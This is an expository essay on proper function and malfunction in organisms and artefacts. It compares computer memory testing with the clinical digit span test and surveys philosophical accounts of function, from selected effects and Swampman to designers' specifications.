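# Proper function in organisms, machines and minds, and the limits of functional testing

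## What it means for something to work as it should

The proper function of a thing is what it is supposed to do, which may differ from what it actually does. Physicians rely on this concept when they call a kidney diseased, as do engineers when they reject a part that doesn't meet its requirements. Philosophers have argued since Plato and Aristotle about whether anything in nature is *for* anything, and if so, what makes it so. Every test of whether something works also depends on the concept, because the tester must already have some idea of what counts as working. This is easy to establish for a computer part but much harder for a human mind, even when the two tests look alike.

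### Two memory tests

Memtest86+ is a free program that checks a computer's working memory, a large array of cells that each hold a one or a zero. Most intermittent faults in such memory occur when writing to one cell also changes its neighbour. Memtest86+'s *Dev & Nightly* page describes how the program finds these faults. It first fills the memory with a known pattern. Then, starting at the lowest address, it checks that the pattern there has not changed, writes the opposite pattern (ones for zeros and zeros for ones) and moves up to the next address. When it reaches the top, it repeats the process on the way down. If a value it reads differs from the value it wrote, it prints the address and both values, labelled "Expected" and "Found".

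The other test, digit span, takes place in a clinic. It is part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a set of mental tests for people aged 16 to 90. Under the PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* for working memory, a trained examiner reads out 14 sequences of three to nine digits, and the patient repeats each one in the same order. In a second part, the patient repeats sequences backwards. Examiners usually read one digit per second. In *Comparison of ziprasidone and olanzapine on cognitive function in patients with schizophrenia*, a 2025 study from China, the examiners kept background noise down, stopped after two failures in a row, and compared the scores with those of a reference population.

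Suppose the computer and the patient both pass their memory tests. The owner concludes that the computer's memory works, and the clinician concludes that the patient's does. Both conclusions go beyond what was observed. Every tested address in this computer returned what the program had written there, for the patterns used and for as long as the run lasted. The *Technical Information* for MemTest86, a related program, points out that a reduced set of patterns can miss a faulty module. The patient repeated sequences up to a certain length in a quiet room on one afternoon.

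A bad result has even more possible explanations. The Memtest86+ developers warn that some of the errors it reports are not caused by bad memory, because the test also exercises the processor, caches and motherboard, and the program cannot identify which component caused an error. They recommend removing modules or swapping them between slots to find the faulty part. A patient who has trouble repeating five digits may have a poor memory, or he may be hard of hearing, worried or uninterested. A clinician cannot remove his memory and test it elsewhere, and so has to use other tests to narrow down the causes.

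The standards differ too. In the computer, a single wrong bit is unacceptable, and the developers advise correcting every valid error, including errors that might never show up in normal operation. In the clinic, the examiner keeps lengthening the sequences until the patient fails or the list runs out, so nearly everyone eventually fails. Failing at eight digits is therefore not by itself a sign that something is wrong, and the clinician has to know how other people score to judge whether a score is too low.

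### What a thing does and what it is for

The word "function" can mean an activity or a purpose, and the two senses are easy to confuse. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, the Princeton philosopher John Burgess (2016) finds both in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines a function as "an activity or purpose natural to or intended for a person or thing". He observes that pumping blood is plainly the activity of a human heart, and plainly the purpose of the Jarvik artificial heart, which an inventor built to do that. Whether pumping blood is also the purpose of a natural heart is contested.

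The philosopher Justin Garson draws a similar line between proper function and what he calls, following Karen Neander, minimal function. A thing's minimal functions are just the activities that its structure permits. Garson's example in *Functions and Populations* (2024) is the kneecap. Its form is its shape and connections, and its minimal function is the knee extension that this form allows. If the kneecap is crushed and the knee no longer extends, nothing has gone wrong in the minimal sense, because the bone has changed and now permits different activities. Saying that the kneecap has stopped doing its job requires the notion of proper function.

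Proper function also separates what a thing is for from its side effects. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Pumping blood seems to be part of why animals have hearts at all, and this explanatory link is a more promising way to identify a function than usefulness. Without such a link, 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) argues, pumping would be just another thing the heart does, like thumping. Side effects can be useful too. A doctor can save a life by listening to the thumping, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) illustrates accidental utility with noses, which hold up glasses.

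Philosophers call proper function "normative". Garson uses the word in a deliberately thin sense, meaning that a thing with a function can fail to perform it. Nobody is to blame when a kidney stops filtering, and a thing can work as it should without doing any good, as a landmine does when it explodes under someone's foot.

Even this thin sense has opponents. Robert Cummins, whose 1975 account of function appeals to many biologists and psychologists, analyses a function as the contribution a part makes to some capacity of the whole, and he explicitly rejects the demand that a theory of function make room for malfunction. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its inner wall lacks the function of circulating it. Paul Davies and Arno Wouters likewise deny that biologists need the notion of malfunction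 when they attribute functions. Garson replies that much of medicine would then make no sense, since one of its main tasks is to document how parts of the body fail to do what they are supposed to do. The dispute remains open for the study of living things in general, but testing needs the notion of malfunction. If a part lost its function by failing a test, no test could ever show that the part was not performing that function.

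### Malfunction and other ways to fail

A thing malfunctions when it does not or cannot perform its proper function because something is wrong with the thing itself. Many failures have other causes. A toaster that leaves the bread cold is malfunctioning if its heating element has burnt out. If the design specifies the wrong spring, even a perfectly built toaster will release the bread too early, and the fault is a design error. An owner who wrecks the toaster by drying socks in it has misused it. A sound toaster on a supply with half the voltage it needs is in an unsuitable environment.

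Engineers make some of these distinctions in their glossaries. A list of reliability terms, IISE's *Z94.16*, separates misuse from failures caused by a weakness in the item itself under stresses within its stated capabilities. The handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines misuse as operation outside the specified stress, and lists wear-out and design as other causes of failure. A weakness "in the item itself" could be either a malfunction or a design error, and telling which requires looking beyond the single item. If other correctly built copies fail in the same way, the design is at fault. If the same item stops failing when it is moved to another setting, the original setting may be the cause.

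According to the Memtest86+ developers, a memory module may work well in one computer and produce errors in another, though neither the module nor the computer is necessarily bad, because some combinations are incompatible. MemTest86 similarly advises that memory a vendor insists is good may be unable to run reliably at high speed, and that slower motherboard settings sometimes eliminate the errors.

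A flaw known as rowhammer is harder to classify. When a program repeatedly activates one row of cells, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip their bits, even though the program never accessed those rows. MemTest86 describes this as a "fundamental defect" of modules from 2010 onwards, and a defect common to a whole generation of products looks like a design error. The Memtest86+ developers, however, treat their rowhammer test as adversarial, leave it off by default, and do not count a flipped bit as evidence of a defective cell under normal use. That brings the case closer to misuse. Which description fits better depends on what the makers promised the memory would withstand, which cannot be determined by examining the chip.

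### Where the standard comes from

The handbook's entry on failure includes the remark "Meaningless without performance spec". A specification states what a device must do, independently of how the device behaves. For example, a kettle's label gives the amount of water it can boil at a given voltage. If the maker instead wrote each label by recording what that kettle did, even a leaking kettle would meet its specification.

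A specification can itself be wrong. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) defines a system's function as what people intend it to do, and its specification as a description of that function. On this account, service can fail because the system does not comply with the specification or because the specification does not describe the function adequately. Engineers also define failure in different ways. In *Failure of Engineering Artifacts*, Del Frate (2012) finds a traditional definition that much of the profession shares, along with several others. Still, to find out what a manufactured thing is supposed to do, one generally goes back to the people who made it.

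Organs have no designers, at least none that biologists are willing to appeal to. Garson's *Function and Teleology* illustrates the difficulty with a camera, which malfunctions when it cannot do what its manufacturer made it to do. Kidneys filter blood, and some also form stones. Since a kidney has no manufacturer, something else has to make it true that it is supposed to filter blood and not to form stones.

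Philosophers who want to keep proper functions without a creator most often ground them in a history of selection. On this view, the heart is for pumping because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. Burgess argues that there is no purpose without an agent, so a Darwinian can state what the heart does but not what it is for. If he is right, makers' intentions are the only source of the standard for working properly, and talk of diseased kidneys relies on an engineering idea that biology cannot justify. If Garson is right, selection is a second source. Both sources lie outside the present behaviour of the thing. The engineer's requirements and the ancestors' history stay the same when a part breaks, which is why a broken part can still have the function that it fails to perform.

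### What a test adds

Testing a thing means putting it in chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. The tester therefore needs a general standard and also a reference answer for each trial, meaning the output that counts as correct. The answers at the back of a mathematics textbook serve this purpose only because someone other than the pupil worked them out. In the memory program Memtest86+, the reference answer is the "Expected" value, and in the clinic it is the row of digits on the examiner's sheet. Memtest86+ is not fully independent, because it runs on the computer it is testing, and a processor faulty enough to crash the operating system will most likely crash Memtest86+ too.

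In engineering, a system's reliability is how consistently it gives correct results in stated conditions. A car that starts every winter morning is reliable in this sense. Psychologists also apply the word to tests, where it means how repeatable the scores are. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a row is reliable in the psychologists' sense, even if it is always off by four kilos.

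Researchers usually express the repeatability of a test as a correlation between two sittings, where 1 means perfect agreement in how people rank. *Blunted Cardiovascular Reactivity Predicts Worse Performance in Working Memory Tasks* cites 0.83 for digit span in the Wechsler scale. *What Does the n-Back Task Measure as We Get Older?* gives much lower figures, 0.42 for middle-aged and 0.56 for older people, though these are for forward repetition alone, which may explain part of the gap. *Improving digit span assessment of short-term verbal memory* (2011) found that computerised presentation with a finer measure of span improved repeatability. Going by the lower figures, a single score is a rather loose guide to what the same person would score next time.

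Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam with long, wordy problems may turn out to measure reading. Small details of procedure can also change what a digit span test measures. If the examiner's voice rises and falls, the patient may find it easier to group the digits, and the score may then overstate his ability, which is why the examiners in *Eight brain structures mediate the age-related alterations of the working memory* kept to a constant pitch. Researchers also describe the ability differently. *Beyond vascularization* treats forward repetition as a measure of attention and short-term memory and only backward repetition as a measure of working memory, whereas the PhenX protocol classifies both under working memory. The problem hardly arises with a memory module, because its only function is to store values and return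 them, and the test checks whether it does so.

Digit span is also among the easiest mental abilities to test, because the examiner knows exactly which digits she read out. Nobody has a comparable answer key for how well a person judges character or weighs evidence, and no maker left a specification for either. What does a test need to show that something works, and how much of that can anyone obtain when testing a mind?

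## Function in organisms: what a trait was selected for

According to the selected-effects account, organs get their proper functions from a history of selection. If this is right, a heart can fail to meet a standard even though nobody set it. The details of the account have been difficult to work out, and they affect which organs and parts of a mind count as malfunctioning.

### Three definitions

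Biologists who say that zebra stripes are for deterring biting flies usually mean to explain why zebras have stripes. This is puzzling because a zebra has its stripes before they deter any flies, so that effect can't have caused them. Garson's solution is that earlier zebras with stripes were bitten less and left more offspring than plain ones, which is part of why there are striped zebras today.

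In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula for this idea: X has the function F if X is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there. Thumping is also a consequence, but hearts are not there because they thump. Wright meant the formula to cover artefacts too, and it fits a kettle, which is in the kitchen because it boils water.

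The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out two faults that later philosophers found in the formula. First, the formula seems to imply that a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping, because pumping is not a consequence of its being there. Second, the formula counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current running through him keeps him from letting go, he is holding the pole because doing so lets the current through. By the formula, letting the current through is then the function of his grip. Wright accepted the second criticism and later required the effect to be a benefit of some kind.

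Ruth Millikan's definition of 1984 avoids both faults by spelling out the history. It applies to things that are copies, or copies of copies, of earlier things, and it requires that the copying happened partly because of what the earlier things did. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, call it the most careful definition in the literature. For a particular heart, it comes to this:

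1. Some of the heart's ancestors pumped blood.
2. Among those ancestors and the other things around at the time, the ones with a heart's structure tended to be the ones that pumped, partly because that structure causes pumping.
3. The link between the structure and the pumping helps to explain why this heart exists.

Parents pass on genes that direct the building of a new heart, rather than hearts copying themselves. Millikan therefore counts an older heart as an ancestor of a newer one if the genes that built the older heart are ancestors of the genes that built the newer one. Her third condition is the most important because it separates the heart's function from its other effects. Earlier hearts thumped as reliably as they pumped, and their structure caused both, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals went on having hearts.

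Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, offered a shorter definition for biology alone: a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness is an animal's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring or through relatives it helps. The heart's function, for example, is to pump, because pumping kept ancestral animals alive long enough to breed, which spread the genes for building hearts that pump.

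A baby's heart that has never been able to pump still has the function of pumping on Millikan's and Neander's accounts, because their conditions concern what earlier hearts did. The heart has this function because of where it came from, just as a rock is volcanic because of where it came from. According to Garson, what the heart is supposed to do depends on its history, while whether it can do it depends on its present condition.

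The account appeals largely because it claims that a trait's function explains why the trait exists, but Christie and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. They accept the zebra example if flies have a fixed dislike of stripes. But if flies instead evolve to specialise in whatever pattern is most common, stripes protect zebras only because most other animals are plain, and would attract flies if striped animals became the majority. Stripes have the same function in both cases, but in the second, citing that function leaves out the rarity that explains why stripes spread. Similarly, among the Gouldian finches of northern Australia, there is about one aggressive red-headed bird for every three milder black-headed ones. The function of the aggression is to win nest holes, but this does not explain why a quarter of the birds are red-headed. In the biologists' models, the red-headed population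 collapses without the black-headed one.

Garson claims only that past selection is part of the explanation for a trait's presence at some frequency, which may be very low. In the ruff, a wading bird, 1 per cent of males mimic females, and he holds that their unusual features still have functions. Christie and colleagues reply that a partial explanation can be a poor one if it omits the main cause. The dispute makes little difference for hearts, whose advantage does not depend on being rare, but it matters more for traits whose value depends on what other animals are doing.

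### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Natural selection takes generations, but much of what is in a mind, such as the concept of a microwave oven, appears within one lifetime. Millikan accounts for such cases with derived functions. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains these using Millikan's example of a chameleon. If the pigment mechanism in the chameleon's skin is for camouflage (it may actually be for signalling to other chameleons), its function is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a rug with a pattern that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism is supposed to produce that pattern. No earlier chameleon had this skin pattern, so it was not itself selected for, but it has the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators, which comes from the mechanism that produced it.

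A concept could get its function in the same way. If people inherit a mechanism for forming a concept of whatever they have just come across, then someone hearing about democracy for the first time acquires a concept whose derived function is to collect and store information about democracies. The explanation works only if such a mechanism exists, which Roloff regards as plausible. If it does, Millikan's theory needs no addition, because a derived function is just an inherited function described in a particular setting.

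Garson argues that selection can create functions directly, without copying, when some things last longer than others because of what they do. A developing brain forms many more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, than it will keep. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) describes how synapses that fire together tend to survive while others disappear. Learning by trial and error is similar. An infant may come to use a piercing cry after discovering that it brings the father sooner than a softer one. On Garson's view, both the surviving synapse and the cry have acquired new functions.

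But rocks also outlast one another. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, yet nobody thinks that the function of hardness is to withstand erosion or that a crumbling rock has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that selection takes place only in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas scattered rocks erode independently. Critics responded with cases in which rocks do affect one another, such as rocks grinding together in a heap, rolling down a mountain or turning in a rock tumbler. In 2024 he added that the members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another through their use of a common resource. Animals crowding round a water hole do this, but rocks in a tumbler damage each other without using any common resource.

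Requiring copying would not have excluded the unwanted cases, because clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned either. However, the new restriction also excludes a case that the biologist Richard Lewontin counted as natural selection, in which two strains of bacteria grow at different rates in one test tube without affecting each other. On Garson's definition, whatever made one strain grow faster would gain no function from that process. Applying the definition to synapses also requires showing that they affect one another through a shared resource.

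Acquired functions can conflict with inherited ones. Dopamine is a chemical that normally strengthens behaviour leading to rewards such as food. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines raise its level, so they strengthen behaviour that leads to more of the drug. Garson and the philosopher David Papineau conclude that the strengthened connections have the function of making the person seek the drug. Roloff argues that Millikan's theory gives these connections derived functions too, so the case does not favour Garson's version over hers. Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's version lets one trait have contrary functions, such as pursuing food and pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of food. Garson accepts this but replies that the older account has the same feature, because selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals, as may happen with sexual aggression in insects called water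 striders. His reply shows that the problem is not peculiar to his theory, but it leaves open which of the two functions a doctor should use as the standard.

### Swampman and other hard cases

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroying his body as he stands nearby and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and appears to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson was interested in whether such a creature would have thoughts, but the story also raises a problem about functions. Swampman's heart pumps blood exactly as Davidson's did, but it has no ancestors. The selected-effects account therefore implies that the heart has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped beating.

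Millikan replies that she is proposing a theory of what functions are, much as chemists propose that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and that people's reactions to imaginary cases do not refute such a theory. Neander thinks that philosophers should analyse concepts instead, but she analyses the concept that biologists use, and biologists never meet animals without ancestors. In *Function Without Purpose* (1994), the philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder criticise the selected-effects account on other grounds, but they agree that miraculous creatures (their example is lions that spring into existence) are irrelevant to it.

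That defence is adequate for biology as it stands, but less satisfying to someone who wants to know what a medical test detects. A cardiologist would examine Swampman's heart as she would any other, and she could not tell from her measurements that it had no function.

A new mutation is a less fanciful case. Suppose an animal is born with an enzyme that lets it digest a plant its relatives cannot eat. On this account, the enzyme has no function until selection has favoured it, even though it is useful from the start. García-Valdecasas and Deacon report a standard criticism, that it seems odd for the same enzyme to become functional only in the animal's descendants. Roloff accepts this consequence. It is less odd than it seems, because the first enzyme arose by chance and its usefulness is luck, like a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It remains unclear how much selection a trait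 needs before it has a function, and some philosophers conclude that traits have functions to a greater or lesser degree.

Vestigial organs raise the opposite problem. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight, and if all past selection counted towards function, every emu's wings would be malfunctioning. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection. For Griffiths, "recent" means a period long enough for the trait to have started to degenerate if it had contributed nothing to fitness. Human hearts still have their function on this account, because selection continues to remove mutations that damage them. Selection has nothing to remove if no harmful variants arise for a while. Peter Schwartz suggests that a trait keeps its function during such a period as long as it remains useful.

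Paul Davies denies that biology needs the notion of malfunction, and has also argued that the selected-effects account cannot provide it. Selection favoured hearts that could pump over hearts that could not. He reasons that the selected type is therefore the heart that can pump. A heart that cannot pump does not belong to that type, so it would have no selected function that it could fail to perform.

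The best reply is to classify hearts by descent before asking what they do. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg begin with the lineage of inherited parts a heart belongs to, then divide that lineage wherever selection for a particular effect starts or stops. A malformed heart belongs to the lineage because the baby inherited it in the usual way, and it falls within a stretch where selection favoured pumping. Anatomists already classify organs without considering what they are for. Amundson and Lauder point out that mammalian heart muscle has a unique microscopic structure, with special junctions between the cells, so an anatomist could identify even a heart that had never pumped. They were arguing against Neander's claim that only function can distinguish hearts from other things, but their point supports her reply to Davies. The boundary remains vague, because Millikan requires only that a malformed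 organ developed in approximately the normal way and does not specify how close to normal that development must be.

### The nearest effect or a remote one

By pumping, a heart circulates blood, which brings nutrients to cells and so keeps the animal alive. Selection favoured hearts for all of these effects, so it is not obvious which of them is the function. Many philosophers answer that they all are. A cardiologist who describes the heart's function as pumping and a lung specialist who describes it as supplying the cells are both correct.

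In *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, Fagerberg and Garson agree with the cardiologist. They hold that the heart's function is only its most immediate effect, the one it produces without first doing something else. They treat circulating the blood as the function of the whole circulatory system, and the heart's more remote effects as benefits of its performing its function.

The choice matters because it changes which parts count as broken. Neander's example is a female mammal that cannot conceive because her fallopian tubes are blocked. If every part of the reproductive system had the function of producing a pregnancy, her ovaries would be failing too, although nothing is wrong with them. Neander kept the remote functions but judged malfunction by the nearest one. Fagerberg and Garson consider this needlessly complicated, and add an example from the philosopher David Buller. When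 a car's engine stops, every component fails to make the car go, but a mechanic would waste her time replacing the crankshaft if the fault were elsewhere.

They also argue that functions are the distinctive contributions of different parts. If remote effects counted, the heart, the liver and the lungs would all have the same function, keeping the animal alive. This argument is weaker than the one about repairs, because someone who believes in remote functions can say that organs share some functions and differ in others. The biologists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, for example, held in a classic 1965 account of functional anatomy that the muscles and bones of a jaw usually share the jaw's biological role, such as chewing food.

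The case for nearest functions is strongest where a healthy organ is in the wrong surroundings. Male glow-worms find females by their light, and street lighting can prevent them from doing so. The male's eyes are then malfunctioning if their function is to find a mate, but healthy if judged by their nearest effect. Jerome Wakefield has defended remote functions with the case of a gosling that fixes on a porcupine as its mother. He thinks that something in the gosling is malfunctioning, because it would go on following porcupines even with its real mother beside it. Fagerberg and Garson question whether any part is. The mechanism that fixes on the first large moving object did so, and the resulting image in the brain guides the gosling towards the thing it depicts.

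Fagerberg and Garson go further and deny that a trait can fail to perform its function unless something is wrong with it. Garson himself had used an unplugged toaster as a counterexample in 2019. They answer that a toaster's function is to heat its coils when someone presses the lever and the power is on, so it isn't supposed to heat anything while unplugged. They call this a response function and believe that many organs have one. Millikan maintains the older view that traits with nothing wrong with them often fail to perform their functions because the conditions around them are unsuitable. The two views may differ mainly in wording. On either view, a tester who wants to find out whether a part has malfunctioned must know the conditions in which it was supposed to act, and Fagerberg and Garson concede that this requires a detailed model of its surroundings.

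### Rival accounts of function

Two examples show how the selected-effects account differs from its rivals. In the first, a baby is born with a heart that cannot pump. In the second, an infection leaves everybody with a heart that pumps half as much blood as before. On this account all these hearts are malfunctioning, because neither a birth defect nor an infection changes what selection favoured in the past. The standard for a working heart would eventually change if the weakness lasted for a great many generations and selection no longer favoured stronger hearts.

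Robert Cummins's causal-role account has no such standard, because a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacity of the whole that a scientist wants to explain. Amundson and Lauder illustrate this with the jaw of a fish that crushes snails. One muscle may be much too weak to crush a shell, but its function in the jaw is to swing a bone into place at the right moment to support the bite. On this account, the baby's heart does not have the function of pumping, because it does not pump, and the infected hearts have the function of pumping however much blood they actually pump. A physiologist could explain why everybody was tired, but on this account she would have no reason to say that the hearts were pumping less than they should.

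Critics add that Cummins's definition gives functions to things that plainly have none, such as clouds, which contribute to the water cycle by making rain. Cummins replies that an analysis is worth giving only when the organisation is complex and the parts are either much simpler than the whole or different in kind from it. Clouds and earthquakes do not meet these conditions. This reply explains why scientists don't analyse such cases in terms of functions, but it also makes having a function depend partly on how interesting the explanation is.

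For Christopher Boorse, the function of a heart is the contribution that hearts typically make to survival and reproduction among members of the same species, sex and age group. A heart is diseased if it performs well below the typical level. The baby's heart is diseased by this test, but after the infection weak hearts are typical, so nobody's heart is below normal. Boorse responds by measuring the typical level over a longer period, so that a recent epidemic does not alter it. That deals with the infection, but a defect that had always affected everyone would still be normal. One advantage of his account over selection history is that researchers can find out what is typical by measuring a sample of living people.

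Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed the organizational account in 2009. A living body constantly maintains itself, and on their view a part has a function if it helps to maintain the body that maintains it. Different parts must also make different contributions, which excludes simple self-sustaining things such as a candle flame. Each heart's function depends on what it does for its own body, so it doesn't matter how many people have weak hearts. If the infected hearts still keep their owners alive, they still have their function. The baby's heart is harder to explain, because a heart that contributes nothing seems to have no function it could fail to perform. Defenders of the account have since tried to define malfunction by what the body's own regulation requires of an organ.

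Garson objects that too many things would have functions under the organizational account. Suppose a miner's bad knee keeps him at home on the day of a fatal accident. The defect has helped keep him alive, and his living body continues to maintain the defective knee. On this account, the heart has a function for much the same reason, so it is hard to say why the defect does not. Supporters have proposed conditions to exclude such cases, but Garson argues that none of them works.

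These accounts contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, and there are good reasons to think they are not. Functional anatomists study what a structure can do, including things it never does in nature. Bock and von Wahlert suggested testing a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length even if the living animal never shortens it by more than 10 per cent. Selection cannot have favoured a capacity that no animal used, but anatomists have reason to record it because later generations may evolve to use it. Amundson and Lauder conclude that biologists cannot replace causal-role functions with selected effects.

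Garson agrees that scientists use the word "function" in more than one sense, but he insists that only selected effects can explain why traits exist and how they malfunction. This modest pluralism fits what biologists and doctors do. Causal-role analysis can explain how the fish's jaw crushes a snail and, equally well, how a deformed jaw fails to. But calling the deformed jaw defective requires a standard that this analysis doesn't provide. That standard could come from selection, as Garson holds, or from comparison with other fish, as Boorse holds.

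### Finding out what selection favoured

William Harvey worked out what the heart does about two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Critics of the selected-effects account ask how he could have discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection. Defenders answer that he didn't need to know about it, just as people could recognise gold before anyone knew its atomic number. Harvey correctly inferred the heart's function from what hearts were doing. His method works when a trait's present use is a good guide to what selection favoured.

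It may not be possible to find out what a trait was selected for, as insect wings show. In 1985 the biologists Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl tested models of insects with very short wings, as early winged insects might have had. The short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage, but they helped warm the body, and warm muscles contract faster. Wings may therefore have begun as a way of keeping warm and become useful for flight only once they were large enough. The origin of wings matters less if a trait's function depends on recent selection, but large wings still help insects control their temperature, and Amundson and Lauder think it virtually impossible to find the point at which selection for flight began. They describe this as a best case, because engineers understand the physics of air and heat well enough to build such models.

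Biologists can also observe selection as it happens. They mark individual insects, record how long each can fly and how often it mates, and see whether average flight time rises. If it does, they know the effect that selection favoured, but they may not know which trait produced it. Wing area may have increased along with muscle mass, enzyme activity and leg length, because the same genes influence many parts of the body. An experimenter in a laboratory knows what she selected for, but in the wild it is very hard to separate the changes that selection favoured from those that merely came with them.

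Amundson and Lauder infer that anatomists can rarely identify a trait's selected effects. The heart is an unusually easy case. An animal whose heart does not pump soon dies, so selection almost certainly still removes mutations that stop the heart from pumping.

Nothing comparable is available for most cognitive capacities, and each of the anatomist's difficulties is worse. An anatomist can at least identify the bone or muscle whose history she wants to know, but a psychologist has to infer a capacity such as reasoning from test results that also depend on attention, memory and motivation. A fossil skull shows roughly how large a brain was, but not how its owner weighed evidence. Nobody can run a selection experiment on people over many generations. Where a capacity depends on learning, the relevant selection may have been among one person's synapses in childhood, with no record kept. Christie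 and colleagues add that the assumptions under which a selected effect explains a trait are least likely to hold for the evolution of representation, partly because signals and receivers' responses evolve together.

Garson's examples from psychology are tentative. He says male jealousy "perhaps" has the function of making men wary of infidelity. On his account, whether attention deficit hyperactivity disorder is a malfunction or a different way of functioning depends on how it evolved. Some evolutionary theorists conjecture that psychopathy, or at least the lack of empathy that goes with it, is an advantage as long as it stays rare. If they are right, a man without empathy may have nothing wrong with him in the biological sense. If they are wrong, he may be malfunctioning, even though his behaviour and his score on any test of empathy would be the same.

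## Function in artefacts: what the makers specified

An artefact is a thing that people make for a purpose. Its proper function is easier to discover than a heart's, because one can often ask the maker or look at the drawings, whereas nobody recorded what natural selection favoured in ancestral hearts. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether what the maker says settles what that function is.

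### Designers, users and copies

Two difficult cases illustrate the disagreement. The first is a prototype that never worked. Suppose an inventor builds the first machine for peeling oranges, but it only ever squashes them. The second is the pipe cleaner, which manufacturers originally made for tobacco pipes but children now bend into animals.

The simplest account appeals to the designer's intention. An orange-peeling machine that fails is still for peeling oranges, because its inventor built it to peel them. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker bases her definition of malfunction on this idea, as *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) explains. For Baker, an artefact malfunctions when a competent person tries to use it for its intended function, in the conditions its designer had in mind, and it fails. The function must also be physically possible. The orange machine therefore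 malfunctions, but an amulet against evil spirits does not, because no object could keep them away. Her definition doesn't distinguish a badly built machine from a badly designed one, so an engineer would still have to compare the machine with its drawings to tell which it is.

Pipe cleaners are a harder case for this account. If the original designer's intention determines an artefact's function, a pipe cleaner that can't hold up a child's model giraffe isn't malfunctioning, just as a screwdriver isn't malfunctioning if it bends while opening a tin of paint. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, make a similar point about a telephone used to prop a door open. If the door swings shut, the telephone isn't a malfunctioning doorstop, because it was never a doorstop. But manufacturers now make brightly coloured pipe cleaners for the craft trade, and it would be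 odd to judge these by what an earlier designer wanted. A defender of the account can say that the newer makers' intentions count for the newer pipe cleaners. This doesn't settle how to judge an old packet that a school has bought for making animals.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start instead from what users do. In their book *Technical Functions* (2010), a use plan is a series of actions in which someone uses an object to reach a goal. For a tea bag, the plan is to put it in a cup, pour on boiling water, wait, and take it out. Designers work out such plans and pass them on to users. The object's function is the capacity that makes the plan work, and people may ascribe it only if they can justify believing that the object has it. The inventor can call his machine a peeler as long as his calculations give him good reason to expect it to peel oranges, but each orange it squashes weakens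 that justification. A teacher who works out how to make a giraffe from pipe cleaners, and then shows other teachers, has done part of a designer's job. Relative to her plan, holding a bent shape is a function of the pipe cleaners in the old packet too.

A third account treats artefacts much as the selected-effects account treats organs. Beth Preston ties an artefact's proper function to the reasons people keep reproducing things of its kind. Factories keep making pipe cleaners partly because they hold a bent shape, so holding a shape has become one of their proper functions. Nobody makes screwdrivers because they open paint tins, so opening tins is only a use. The orange machine has no predecessors, and Preston accepts that a new prototype has no proper function, just as the first useful enzyme of its kind has none on the selected-effects account. Millikan also appeals to copying, but her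 account can give the machine a derived function. The inventor's intention has the function of producing a machine that peels, and the machine gets its function from that intention, as the chameleon's new skin pattern gets one from the pigment mechanism.

Preston's verdict on prototypes is awkward for engineers, who test prototypes more than anything else and could not do so if a prototype were not supposed to do anything. For testing, the designer's intention has to count, either directly or by Millikan's route. Use plans also help, by showing how the tester should handle the object and in what conditions.

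Jansen also distinguishes having a malfunction from malfunctioning. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel has a malfunction even while it stands in the garage, because it wouldn't start if someone tried to drive it. It is malfunctioning only when someone turns the key and it doesn't start. A good test includes turning the key, because that reveals a hidden malfunction. Toyoshima and Jansen add that no car has the function of driving while chained to a block of concrete, just as no toaster is supposed to heat while unplugged.

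### Specifications and what they leave out

A specification puts part of the designer's intention into a form that other people can check a device against. It also settles what is at fault when the device and the description differ. If a door's width differs from a surveyor's drawing of the house, the drawing is wrong, but if it differs from the architect's drawing, the door is wrong. Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, argues that a description becomes a specification when people use it as they would the architect's drawing, settling on it before they judge the device and treating any mismatch as a fault in the device.

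A maker can still change the specification after a product is made, as Intel did with some early 386 processors. These gave wrong results when multiplying 32-bit numbers at particular temperatures, voltages and speeds, because the circuit layout left too little electrical margin. Intel sold the faulty chips with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY", according to *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024). The label made chips that failed the original specification acceptable without any change to the silicon, and this was harmless as long as buyers read it.

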